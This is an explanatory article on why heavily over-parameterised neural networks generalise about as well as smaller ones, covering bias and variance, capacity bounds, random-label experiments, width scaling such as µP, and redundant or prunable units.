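# Why heavily over-parameterised neural networks give results similar to smaller ones, and what this means for overfitting

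## What is an over-parameterised network, and why was it expected to overfit?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, which a training procedure sets using examples. An over-parameterised network has more parameters than it needs to fit its training examples exactly. Statisticians traditionally advised against building such a model because it can overfit, meaning that it fits chance patterns and mislabelled examples in its training data and then does badly on new examples. Yet for the same task and amount of data, a network far larger than the task seems to need often does about as well on new examples as a much smaller one, and sometimes better.

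### The parts of a network, counted

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images. Each is a grid of 28 by 28 grey values, so a network for this task takes 784 numbers as input. Suppose it passes them to a hidden layer of 1,000 units. Each unit multiplies every input by its own adjustable weight, adds up the products and an adjustable bias, and puts the sum z through a fixed non-linear function. This is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs z if z is positive and zero otherwise. The network has ten outputs, one per digit, and each is a weighted sum of the 1,000 unit values plus a bias. The network's answer is the digit with the largest output.

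The hidden layer has 784 × 1,000 = 784,000 weights and 1,000 biases, and the output layer has 10,000 weights and 10 biases, for a total of 795,010 parameters, or about 13 per training image. A layer's width is the number of units in it, and doubling the width here would roughly double the parameter count. In convolutional networks, the most common kind for images, a unit is a filter, a small pattern of weights that the network applies at every position in the image.

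Training starts from random weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a small random batch of examples, computes a loss that measures how wrong the outputs are, works out whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce that loss, and moves every parameter a small step in that direction. It then repeats this with the next batch. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch, and training often runs for dozens or hundreds of them. Training error is the share of training examples the network gets wrong, and test error is the same measure for examples kept out of training. A low training error with a much higher test error is the usual sign of overfitting.

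Regularisers are standard methods for limiting overfitting. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step, which under plain SGD is the same as adding a penalty on their squared size. Early stopping ends training once the error on held-out data stops improving, even if the training error could still fall.

### Bias and variance

Imagine collecting many training sets of the same size from the same source and training a fresh network on each. At any given input their predictions will scatter. Bias is the distance between the average prediction and the right answer, and variance is the spread of the predictions around their average. For squared error the parts add up exactly:

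expected error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise here is the part of the outcome that no predictor could work out from the input.

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, applied this decomposition to neural networks and wrote that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance". They illustrated this with 100 noisy measurements of a smooth curve. A curve drawn through every point has almost no bias, but all the measurement noise becomes variance. A curve fixed in advance has no variance but is probably wrong. They expected the number of hidden units to move a network between these extremes. A network with one unit would be too rigid, while one with enough units would fit every data point and so depend heavily on the particular sample.

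Their own experiments showed the trade-off on artificial data, but the results on handwritten numerals were more complicated. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) measured bias and variance directly in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*. For each width, they trained 50 networks with one hidden layer on resampled versions of MNIST, without weight decay or other regularisers, and mostly continued training long after the networks had fitted the data. Bias and variance both fell as width grew. The same happened with only 100 training images, once they had tuned the step size for each width.

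Splitting the variance by its source helps to explain this. The part due to the choice of training set rose slowly with width and then levelled off, while the part due to random starting weights fell once the networks were over-parameterised, which lowered the total variance. The finding applies only to width, since depth did not follow the same trend. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) lists nearest-neighbour methods, kernel regression and splines as cases where the classical claim is correct. Even for networks, test error need not fall smoothly as size increases. It can rise around the size at which a network first fits its training data exactly and then fall again, a pattern known as double descent.

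### Bounds that grow with size

The other classical argument is based on capacity, a measure of how many different patterns a class of functions can fit. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling those points yes or no, some function in the class produces that labelling. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the size of the largest set the class can shatter. Straight lines in a plane can shatter any three points that are not in a row, but no set of four, so their VC dimension is three.

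The number of parameters in a model does not always indicate its capacity. The family of sine curves sin(αx), for example, has a single parameter but an infinite VC dimension (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*). In neural networks, however, capacity does grow with the number of parameters. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the VC dimension of the largest-capacity ReLU networks of a given size grows roughly as the product of the number of weights, the number of layers and the logarithm of the number of weights.

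Capacity matters because of a theorem about uniform convergence. With high probability over the choice of training set, every function in the class has a training error within some margin ε of its true error rate. The margin shrinks with more examples and widens with a larger VC dimension. If it is small, a low training error implies a low true error rate, whichever function the training procedure picks.

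Large networks are trained on far fewer examples than these guarantees require. In *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, Baum and Haussler (1989) worked out how many examples would guarantee 90% accuracy on new data for a network that gets at least 95% of its training examples right. Their formula covers units that output only yes or no. For the example network, if it had a single yes-or-no output, the formula gives about 3.2 billion images. They thought the constants far too pessimistic, and dropping those and a logarithmic factor leaves a rule of thumb of ten examples per weight. That is still about 8 million images for 795,010 parameters, and MNIST has 60,000 training images. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) report that as few as 72 hidden units in the first layer make bounds of this type vacuous on MNIST,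 meaning that they allow an error rate of 100% or more.

However, a vacuous bound is compatible with any result, including a very good one, because it only says that the error is below some figure above 100%. The bound is loose because it has to hold for every possible source of data and every function in the class, including functions that SGD would never reach. Baum and Haussler also proved that too few examples can lead to failure, but only "for some distributions" of examples, chosen to make learning as hard as possible. Handwritten digits need not be among them. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a simple class of functions is necessary for a guarantee that holds whatever the data, but that a network can still generalise well without a guarantee. The expectation that large networks would fail was a statistical intuition that went beyond the theorems, which were correct.

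Tighter ceilings on test error are possible if they depend on the solution that training found. Dziugaite and Roy used a different kind of bound, which is lower when a solution's weights can be randomly disturbed without increasing the error much. On a two-class version of MNIST, they obtained ceilings of 16–22% for networks with many more parameters than examples. Strictly, these ceilings apply to networks with randomly disturbed weights. They were loose, since held-out data gave a ceiling of about 3%, but they still ruled out higher error rates.

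### The random-label experiment

The capacity argument could still hold if SGD could reach only a small, simple subset of the many functions a large network can express. The network's effective capacity would then be low, and good test results would be unsurprising.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this by replacing every training label with a random one. Random labels follow no rule, so a network can fit them only by memorising. Training should have failed if the networks' effective capacity were low. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The figures below are for networks trained without weight decay or other explicit regularisers.

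| Network and data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional, 1,649,402 parameters), CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units (1,209,866 parameters), CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 50.51% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | random | 99.34% | 10.61% |
| Inception V3 (convolutional), ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
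| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Zhang and colleagues trained a small Inception network on 50,000 random labels without changing the training settings. It memorised every label and, inevitably, scored at chance on the test images. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. The networks could even fit labels to images of random noise.

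The gap between training and test accuracy was about 14 percentage points with true labels and about 90 with random labels. The architecture, its capacity and the training algorithm were the same in both cases, so no measure computed from those alone can explain why the gaps differed so much. The explanation has to involve the data and how the training algorithm behaves on them.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that regularisers help but are neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. On CIFAR-10, random cropping and weight decay together raised Small Inception's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%. The gain was larger on ImageNet, where the full set of regularisers raised accuracy from 59.80% to 77.84%, but even 59.80% is far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes.

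The experiment shows that large networks can still overfit. When only some of the labels were randomised, the networks fitted the wrong labels along with the right ones, and test error rose steadily with the share of wrong labels. Parameter count is also an incomplete guide to test accuracy, because the way the parameters are connected evidently matters a great deal. The two CIFAR-10 networks in the table are of broadly similar size and both fit the true training labels perfectly, yet their accuracy on the test images differs by 35 percentage points.

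Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network can memorise its training data with relatively few weights. A ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can reproduce any values on n examples with d inputs each. For MNIST, that is 120,784 weights, less than a sixth of the example network's total. Their construction needs one hidden unit per example, and all units share the same input weights, so it does not apply directly to a layer of 1,000 units.

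### Same accuracy, same function, same units

"Similar results" can mean several things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. The weakest claim is that two networks have the same test accuracy, which doesn't show whether they make the same mistakes. If each is right 95% of the time, they might agree on every test image, or they might make mistakes on entirely different images and disagree on 10% of the test set. Researchers call this rate of disagreement churn. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that churn cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates, and notes that accuracy alone does not otherwise determine it. A fair comparison also has to account for accuracy, because two very accurate networks can disagree on only a few images. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of similarity measures, describes one that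 scales the observed disagreement relative to the lowest and highest values possible given the error rates.

A stronger claim is that the networks compute the same function, giving the same output for every input, but this still doesn't tell us how many units they use. If we add an exact copy of a hidden unit and halve the outgoing weights of both, the network has one more unit but computes the same function. A layer of 1,000 units might therefore be doing work that 50 could do, and we would have to look inside the network to find out. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) develops this point for deep linear networks (those with several layers but no ReLU or other non-linearity), in which the function and the activity of the hidden layers can vary independently.

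### One pass or many

In their experiments, Neal and Zhang and their colleagues trained networks on the same examples repeatedly. Comparing the number of parameters with the number of examples makes most sense in that setting, because a network that has memorised an example gets a lower loss when that example is repeated. If training uses each example only once, memorising it brings no such benefit. Every batch is new, so the loss on it before the update is an estimate of the error on new data. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) uses this to argue for single-pass training and names repetition as a primary cause of overfitting.

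Repeating the data also has benefits. Hu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *One Pass ImageNet*, found that accuracy dropped hugely when they made a single pass over ImageNet with settings meant for many passes. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) gives a theoretical counterpart for linear regression. With N examples, d inputs and noise variance σ², the excess error after one pass of SGD is at least proportional to σ²d/N times the condition number, which is the ratio between the data's largest and smallest variance along different directions and can be arbitrarily large. Enough passes remove the condition number from the error and reduce it to about σ²d/(2N). Repetition thus gets more out of each example, but it also makes memorising possible. In the random-label runs of Zhang and colleagues, the network began to fit only after several passes through the training set.

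## Do larger networks learn the same thing as smaller ones?

Larger networks mostly learn the same thing as smaller ones, at least early in training and on easier examples. Narrow and wide networks trained on the same data often make similar predictions, including similar mistakes. The agreement weakens as training continues, especially on hard tasks and when training repeats the same examples many times.

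### An early test with up to 800 hidden units

Caruana, Lawrence and Giles (2000), in *Overfitting in Neural Nets*, began by comparing neural networks with polynomials. They took 21 points on the curve y = sin(x/3) and added random noise of up to 0.25 in either direction. A polynomial of order 2 was not flexible enough to follow the curve, while one of order 10 fitted it well. A polynomial of order 20 matched the training points closely but fitted the curve poorly between them.

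Networks with one hidden layer behaved differently. One hidden unit (4 weights) was too few, but networks with 2 units (7 weights), 10 units (31 weights) and 50 units (151 weights) all gave a good fit. The largest had seven times as many weights as data points, yet it did not overfit noticeably, even without early stopping.

In a second example, the left half of the curve was a gentle wave with 5 training points and the right half was a faster wave with 15. No polynomial order worked for both halves. Order 6 suited the left but was not flexible enough for the right, while higher orders did better on the right but overfitted the left. Networks with up to 100 hidden units fitted both halves without significant overfitting. Overfitting can therefore vary from one region of a function to another, and the networks seemed to use their extra units where the function was complicated.

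Whether a large network's fit stayed smooth depended on the training method. Conjugate gradient, a faster method that takes account of how the slope of the loss changes, reached a lower training error than ordinary gradient descent on the same data but overfitted significantly. Networks trained with it that were large enough to fit the fast wave often overfitted the gentle one. Caruana and colleagues argued that gradient descent from small starting weights needs many updates to produce large weights, so it produces simple functions before complicated ones. Networks trained with conjugate gradient typically ended up with larger weights.

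They then tested networks on seven more realistic problems: pronouncing English text (NETtalk), two parity puzzles, controlling a robot arm, two tasks based on a robot's sonar readings, and steering a car from camera images. The training sets had only 100 to 1,000 examples, and the networks had between 2 and 800 hidden units, or roughly 500 to 100,000 parameters. With early stopping, oversized networks did worse than smaller ones on only three problems (the sonar tasks and the car), and the difference was so small that confirming it statistically took many trials. A network slightly too small usually did worse than one far too large. Small networks needed early stopping too, and on NETtalk some got considerably worse when training went on too long.

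Caruana and colleagues also compared the networks' predictions. They trained NETtalk networks with 10, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 hidden units and kept the version of each that did best on test data. They then trained an 800-unit network and, after every pass through the data, measured the squared difference between its predictions and those of each saved network. The 800-unit network reached its closest match with the 10-unit network first, then with the 25-unit one, then the 50-unit one, and so on. Later its predictions moved away from theirs. Early stopping can therefore leave a large network behaving much like a smaller one.

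The squared difference between models was about 200 to 400, while their squared error against the correct answers was about 1,600. Two models with that much error would differ by about 3,200 if their mistakes were unrelated, so these models were making largely the same mistakes. Part of the reason may be that they all learned from the same small training set.

### The order of learning in later networks

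Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, made a similar comparison on a far larger scale. They collected 151,407 snapshots from 2,296 training set-ups on CIFAR-10 and described each by the probabilities it gave to every class for every training image, which let them compare any two networks without matching up their units. The snapshots could have spread over 450,000 dimensions, but three dimensions captured 76% of the pattern of distances between them, and 50 captured 98%.

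Residual networks are convolutional networks in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. During training, a large residual network followed a similar path to a small one but made more progress with each update. The path depended more on the architecture than on the optimiser or regulariser. The two networks ended at different points, however, with a median test error of 9.6% for the large one (43.9 million parameters) and 17.6% for the small one (0.3 million).

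Language models show the same pattern. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) reports that OPT models of different sizes, up to 175 billion parameters, make similar predictions when they are equally good at predicting text. They also learn the same phenomena in the same order. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined 1,418 snapshots of models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. Early in training, the probability a model gave to a word mostly tracked how common the word was. Later it tracked how often the word followed the previous word, then the previous two words, and so on. The smaller models stayed closer to word frequencies, much as the small NETtalk networks resembled early stages of the large one.

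The task itself probably explains much of this agreement. Any system that learns to predict text will pick up word frequencies early, since they are easy to learn and very useful. Michaelov and colleagues also trained three architectures of similar size on identical data, and after the first 80 steps their word probabilities correlated at 0.93 or higher. The timing of the phases was less consistent than their order. Larger models generally reached each phase sooner in one family, but later in another that had only two sizes.

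### Why doubling the units can leave the function almost unchanged

A shared task does not explain why the number of units should matter so little. One explanation starts from a network with a single hidden layer of N units, whose output is the average of what the units contribute:

f(x) = (1/N) × [a₁φ(w₁·x) + a₂φ(w₂·x) + … + a_Nφ(w_N·x)]

Here wᵢ are the input weights of unit i, φ is the non-linear function (such as the ReLU), and aᵢ is the unit's output weight.

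1. Before training, we draw every unit's weights independently from the same distribution. The output is then a sample average, like the result of an opinion poll. Its variance from one random start to another is proportional to 1/N, so doubling the units is like polling twice as many people from the same population.
2. In a training step, the change to a unit depends on its own weights, the training examples and the network's current error on them. The other units affect it only through the network's output.
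3. A network with N units and one with 2N units have almost the same output and therefore almost the same error. A unit with given weights gets almost the same update in either network, so the two populations of units still match after the step, and so do the outputs.
4. The same reasoning applies to the next step. Small differences carry over and can grow, so networks need more units to stay in agreement through longer training.

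As N approaches infinity, the sampling error disappears and training moves the distribution of units in a predictable way. This is the mean-field limit, one of several infinite-width limits. Any sufficiently wide network approximates it, and the approximation improves with width.

Networks of different widths can therefore agree even when every unit is in use, so similar results don't prove that the wider network has idle units. In the previous section's example, the added units were copies of existing ones. Here they are new draws from the distribution and may differ from every existing unit. Removing one changes little, but only because each unit supplies 1/N of the average. Whether trained networks have redundant or prunable units is a separate question.

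The argument also does not establish how many units are enough. A poll of ten people is a poor guide to a large population, and some functions likewise need a very large sample of units.

### The scaling that the argument needs

The factor 1/N in front of the sum is essential, but it makes the gradient for each unit N times smaller. The learning rate (the size of the training steps) therefore has to grow in proportion to N if the units are to move as far in a wide network as in a narrow one. Combining the 1/N factor with this learning rate is called mean-field scaling. Greg Yang and Edward Hu's maximal-update parameterisation, or µP, extends it to deep networks. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) notes that the two are equivalent for shallow networks.

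Dividing the sum by √N instead produces a different limit. The contributions start with random signs and partly cancel, so N terms of size 1/√N typically add up to about 1. If training then changes each unit's activity by about 1/√N in a helpful direction, each contribution changes by about 1/N, and these changes add up rather than cancel, altering the output by about 1. The wider the network, the less each unit has to change, and in the limit the units do not change what they respond to. This is known as lazy training. When the sum is divided by N, each unit has to change by an amount that does not shrink with width.

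*On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) defines µP by three quantities that must not depend on width: the initial size of the inputs to each layer's units, the rate at which the network's predictions change during training, and the rate at which the activities of its hidden units change during training. The version with √N, usually called the neural tangent kernel (NTK) parameterisation, meets the first two conditions but not the third.

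Most practitioners use neither, choosing instead the standard parameterisation, in which the random starting weights shrink with width but the learning rate has no built-in adjustment. At a fixed learning rate, training changes the network's predictions by amounts that grow without limit as the network gets wider. If the learning rate is small enough to prevent that, the infinitely wide network becomes lazy. Real networks have finite widths, and their units do change what they respond to under this parameterisation, so the averaging argument is only a rough guide to them.

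The choice of scaling also affects how we should interpret experiments on width. Under scalings other than µP, widening a network can change both the number of units and how much each one learns. With µP, how much the units learn does not depend on width, and Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, control it separately by dividing the output by a further constant.

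### How wide is wide enough?

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, tested whether networks of practical size behave like the infinite-width limit. They trained residual networks on images and transformers (the architecture behind most language models) on text, all with µP. In the main experiments they either avoided repeating data or heavily altered the images each time they reused them. They judged a network wide enough if widening it further hardly changed its behaviour.

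| Data | Training | Approximate width needed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (5 million computer-generated images resembling CIFAR-10) | One pass | 128 |
| ImageNet | Four passes with heavily altered images | 512 |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia articles) | One pass | 4,000 |

A transformer's width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each piece of text inside the network. Harder tasks needed more width, but all three figures are within the range practitioners use. The language model GPT-3 had widths of up to 12,288.

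The agreement extended beyond the loss. Vyas and colleagues tracked the score that each network gave to the correct answer for individual test images and hidden words. These scores converged as width increased, moving closer on average to those of the widest network. Networks of different widths also represented the same inputs as similar in their hidden layers, and the transformers linked the same parts of a text.

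Within a layer, the distribution of inputs to the units also matched across widths. The averaging argument predicts this match between populations of units, even though individual units differ. In the image networks, the distributions clearly changed shape during training, so the networks did not agree merely because their units had stayed close to their starting weights.

Agreement at these widths depended on µP. On CIFAR-10, Vyas and colleagues set up µP and NTK networks to behave identically at width 128, then widened both. The µP networks trained slightly faster as they grew, while the NTK networks trained more slowly and did worse. With the standard parameterisation, the widest transformers hardly learned because the learning rate was too high for them. So when a larger network gives worse results, the cause may be its training settings rather than its size.

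### Where narrow networks fall behind

On ImageNet and Wikitext-103, the loss curves of networks of different widths matched early in training, but the narrower networks later fell behind, starting with the narrowest. Vyas and colleagues attributed part of this gap to variance caused by random starting weights. This variance shrinks as 1/width, and averaging the predictions of several networks trained from different starting weights (an ensemble) removes it.

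Averaging over an ensemble reduces variance, but a single wide network still beat ensembles of narrower ones, by a larger margin on harder tasks. Variance therefore does not fully explain why narrower networks do worse. Larger ensembles would not have helped much, since on ImageNet nearly all the benefit came from the first three networks. Vyas and colleagues call the remaining gap the bias of narrower width.

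The averaging argument helps explain this bias. Random differences between narrow networks affect their later updates, so averaging the finished networks does not undo the effects of those differences on training. In a simplified model, Vyas and colleagues found that narrow networks put more of the target function into components that gradient descent learns slowly. In theory, the gap should at first be proportional to 1/width. Late in training, however, how the loss fell with width varied by task and did not follow that rule.

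Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, examined which parts of learning depend on width. They used µP to train small transformers with widths from 128 to 2,048 on WikiText-103. At every step they split the change in each weight matrix into directions and ranked these by their effect on the loss. The top 60 directions accounted for most of the reduction in loss, and their contribution was nearly the same at every width. The benefit of extra width came mostly from the remaining directions and was larger later in training.

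They also trained networks with two layers of weights on CIFAR-10 and identified the images that could be learned using only the top directions. These were the easy images, such as aeroplanes against a plain background. Networks of different widths, trained from different random starts, agreed more on which images were easiest than on which were hardest.

This result depends on the optimiser. The transformers above used Adam, a common variant of SGD that adjusts the step size for each parameter. With Muon, a newer optimiser that spreads each update over more directions, the agreement across widths held only for about the top ten directions, and much more of the improvement came from the remaining directions than with Adam.

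Ghosh and colleagues mainly wanted to explain why a learning rate tuned on a narrow network often works well on a wide one. They suggested that the shared directions determine the best learning rate. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) shows that this can't be the full explanation, because in simple linear networks the improvement can be concentrated in a single direction whether or not the best learning rate settles quickly as width grows. Ghosh and colleagues' measurements are still evidence that networks of different widths share much of what they learn.

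Agreement over a range of widths also doesn't guarantee agreement at larger widths. In one artificial task, Ghosh and colleagues found that the best learning rate for widths up to 8,192 was clearly not the best beyond that. In another, a network had to decide whether a point in 64 dimensions lay inside a sphere, and the best learning rate kept changing as the network grew. They suspect this is because a shallow network needs an enormous number of units to represent such a function.

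### Longer training for larger networks

Vyas and colleagues compared networks of different widths at a fixed training time, and they made no claim about what happens when training time grows with the network. In practice, developers usually train larger language models on more data. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, using transformers of about 10 million to 80 million parameters. They changed only the width, from 768 to 2,048, and gave each network roughly the amount of training that made the best use of its computing budget.

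The larger networks reached lower losses. To compare how training progressed, Qiu and colleagues subtracted an estimate of the lowest achievable loss and rescaled each curve so that its final loss and total computation both equalled one. The rescaled curves were nearly identical. When the learning rate fell to zero by the end of training, the curves for different sizes differed less, for much of the run, than curves for a single size usually differ between random starts.

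The match also broke down in a separate experiment with fully connected networks, where Qiu and colleagues used the same learning rate at every width instead of scaling with µP. The curves differed even for small networks whose final losses were virtually identical, so networks can reach the same final loss through different training progress. Matching curves show that the networks made the same relative progress, but not that they computed the same function, because Qiu and colleagues compared losses and not individual predictions.

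### When training repeats the same examples

Networks of different widths can agree considerably less when they train on repeated data. Vyas and colleagues trained networks for many passes over 200,000 of the CIFAR-5m images. Loss on the training images kept changing with width, even among the widest networks, although these losses were very small. Performance on test images did converge as width increased.

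But when they used 50,000 images and gave half of them wrong labels, the networks overfitted, and their test results differed substantially between widths. Some ensembles of narrow networks even beat ensembles of wider ones. This would make sense if networks of different widths learn the same regular patterns in the data but memorise the exceptions differently, though the experiment did not test that directly.

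Networks of different widths can still behave similarly after a moderate number of passes over the same training data. After 20 passes over CIFAR-10, residual networks of different widths still had similar test error and similar activity in their last hidden layer. On ImageNet, the loss curves for different widths of another convolutional network stayed together for about five passes, then separated sharply as the networks began to overfit.

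### Wide networks, deep networks and their mistakes

Adding layers also makes a network larger. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) compared residual networks of many widths and depths, mostly on CIFAR-10, with 300 passes through the training data. To compare two layers, they measured how similar each layer's responses were for every pair of images, then checked how closely the two patterns of similarity matched. This measure, called centred kernel alignment, runs from 0 to 1 and does not require individual units in one layer to match units in the other.

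Small networks trained from different random starts had similar representations in corresponding layers. The largest networks had many consecutive layers that were very similar to one another but unlike the layers of any other network, even one with the same architecture. Nguyen and colleagues call this the block structure. Outside it, representations were often similar across networks of different widths and depths. Narrower networks also developed the block structure when the training set was smaller, so it depended on network size relative to the amount of data.

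In a follow-up, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022), the same three researchers traced the block structure to a small group of images that produced unusually strong activity. These images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another with the same architecture. Leaving out the 10% of images with the strongest effect removed the block structure in all three networks they checked this way. Adding a penalty during training also prevented it, without making test results worse. The block structure therefore exaggerates how differently these networks represent most images.

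Vyas and colleagues found closer agreement between hidden layers, but they used µP and, in most of their experiments, far more data with little or no repetition. Either difference could explain the closer agreement.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared mistakes on individual images. They trained 100 networks with 62 layers and another 100 with 14 layers, each twice as wide. The two groups had statistically indistinguishable accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they tended to get different images wrong, and they differed much more than two groups of 62-layer networks did. Wider or deeper networks were more accurate than smaller ones on many images, particularly those that smaller networks usually but not always got right, but less accurate on a few.

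On ImageNet, wide and deep networks differed significantly in accuracy on 419 of the 1,000 classes, but the differences were small. Wide networks correctly classified 74.9% of images of structures and geological formations, compared with 74.6% for deep networks. Deep networks were slightly more accurate on consumer goods, at 72.4% compared with 72.1%, and both scored 81.6% on dogs. Class explained only 11% of the variation in the accuracy gap across images, so most of the variation was between individual images rather than between classes.

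## What do the extra units do in a trained network?

Some of the extra units do almost nothing, and others repeat work that the rest of the layer already does. In most networks studied, the share of such units grows with width. The number of useful units usually grows too, but more slowly. Counts vary widely with the definition of an idle unit and the training method.

### One function, three wider networks

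Consider a network with one input x and one hidden unit that computes f(x) = 3·ReLU(x − 1). At x = 3 the hidden unit's value is 2, so the output is 6. We can add a second hidden unit in several ways without changing the function:

| Wider network | Output at x = 3 | Without the first unit | Without the second unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3·ReLU(x − 1) + 0·ReLU(x − 2) | 6 + 0 = 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 1) | 2 + 4 = 6 | 4 | 2 |
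| 103·ReLU(x − 1) − 100·ReLU(x − 1) | 206 − 200 = 6 | −200 | 206 |

A unit is prunable if removing it leaves the network's outputs almost unchanged. ReLU(x − 2) is prunable here because its output weight is zero. A unit is redundant if its activity is a linear combination of the activities of other units in its layer, as with the two copies of ReLU(x − 1). We can delete one copy without changing the function if we add its output weight to the other's.

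Merging the two copies by adding their weights works just as well when the weights are 103 and −100 as when they are 1 and 2. But if we delete one copy without adjusting the other's weight, the output goes from 6 to 206 or −200. Removing units one at a time would therefore make both copies look essential, even though the layer has one more unit than it needs.

A dead unit outputs zero on every input in a large sample. If all the inputs lie between 0 and 10, ReLU(−x − 1) is dead because −x − 1 is always negative. A dead unit is prunable, and it is also redundant because multiplying any other unit's output by zero reproduces it. A prunable unit can also be active. For example, ReLU(x − 2) is active whenever x is above 2, but it has no effect if its output weight is zero.

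In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) showed by construction that a wider network can have more prunable units, more redundant units, both or neither. As an example of neither, suppose each input is eleven bits, and the first bit records whether the number of ones among the other ten is odd or even. If the label equals the first bit, a single unit that reads that bit is enough. A layer of 1,024 units could also get every label right if each unit recognised a different pattern of the other ten bits, and all 1,024 would then be in use.

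### Counting idle units as networks get wider

Casper and colleagues trained several kinds of network at a quarter, a half, one, two and four times their normal width. They used the convolutional networks ResNet18 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet; AlexNet and ResNet56 on CIFAR-10; and small networks with one hidden layer on artificial data. Inception-v3 was too large for their hardware at the two largest widths, so they also trained a version in which they varied the size of only one layer. Test accuracy stayed level or improved as width increased.

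They measured prunability as the share of units they could switch off at random, without retraining, before 20% of the predicted labels on the test set changed. To measure redundancy, they recorded each unit's activity across the test set and used principal component analysis to find the combinations of activities that account for most of the variation. If 30 combinations explained 95% of the variance in a layer of 100 units, they counted 70 of the units as redundant.

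Both tolerances are loose, because a network that changes its answer on one image in five no longer computes the same function, and a pattern of activity with little variance can still matter to the output. Casper and colleagues found similar trends at the other tolerances they tried, which went up to 50% of labels and 15% of variance. In convolutional layers, they counted each position of a filter in the image as a separate unit when measuring prunability, but counted the whole filter as one unit when measuring redundancy.

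They summarised the results as a gain, the factor by which the number of prunable or redundant units grows when width doubles. With a gain of 2, the share of such units stays the same, and with a higher gain it rises. Suppose that a layer of 80 units has 16 prunable ones and that the gain is 2.5:

| Relative width | Units | Prunable | Not prunable | Prunable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 80 | 16 | 64 | 20% |
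| ½ | 160 | 40 | 120 | 25% |
| 1 | 320 | 100 | 220 | 31% |
| 2 | 640 | 250 | 390 | 39% |
| 4 | 1,280 | 625 | 655 | 49% |

The prunable share more than doubles over this range, but the number of units that are not prunable also grows tenfold. In the first doubling, 56 of the 80 new units are not prunable. The number of prunable units also can't keep growing 2.5-fold with each doubling of the layer's width, because it would eventually exceed the total number of units in the layer.

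In the experiments, the gain was above 2 in every case except redundancy in Inception-v3 and prunability in ResNet56 networks trained on random labels. The number of non-prunable and non-redundant units grew with width in every network, so wider networks did use some of their extra width. In most networks, though, this number less than doubled at each step.

Casper and colleagues argue that an untrained network has an expected gain of exactly 2, so any higher gain would be an effect of training. For redundancy, they assume that units with random weights have uncorrelated activities. But units that receive the same inputs are usually correlated. If a thousand linear units receive ten inputs, at most ten of their activities can be linearly independent, even before training. Some of the gain in redundancy may therefore come from the structure of the data.

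The variance of the random starting weights affected which kind of idle unit appeared. Among AlexNets that differed only in this variance, those with more prunable units had fewer redundant ones. Weight decay, altered copies of the training images and dropout (switching off random units during training) had only modest effects on the trends.

A network can have many redundant units and still overfit. At normal width and above, AlexNet and ResNet56 memorised at least 99% of a set of random labels, yet the number of redundant units more than doubled with each doubling of width.

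### Copies that average out noise

Redundant units can still be useful. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) studied the last hidden layer of networks trained on three image tasks. One task was to classify MNIST digits as odd or even, and the other two were to classify the images in CIFAR-10 and in CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They kept a random subset of the layer's units, switched off the rest and tested the network without retraining. They repeated this for 500 random subsets of each size.

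Above a certain size, a subset of the last hidden layer's units did about as well on test images as a whole network whose last hidden layer had only that many units. This threshold was about 50 of 512 units for the digits, 100 of 512 for CIFAR-10 and 200 of 1,024 for CIFAR-100. Subsets above the threshold still classified almost all the training images correctly, and a linear formula could reconstruct nearly all of the full layer's activity from them. The CIFAR-100 layer therefore contained about five groups of 200 units that each carried nearly all of the layer's information. Doimo and colleagues call these groups clones.

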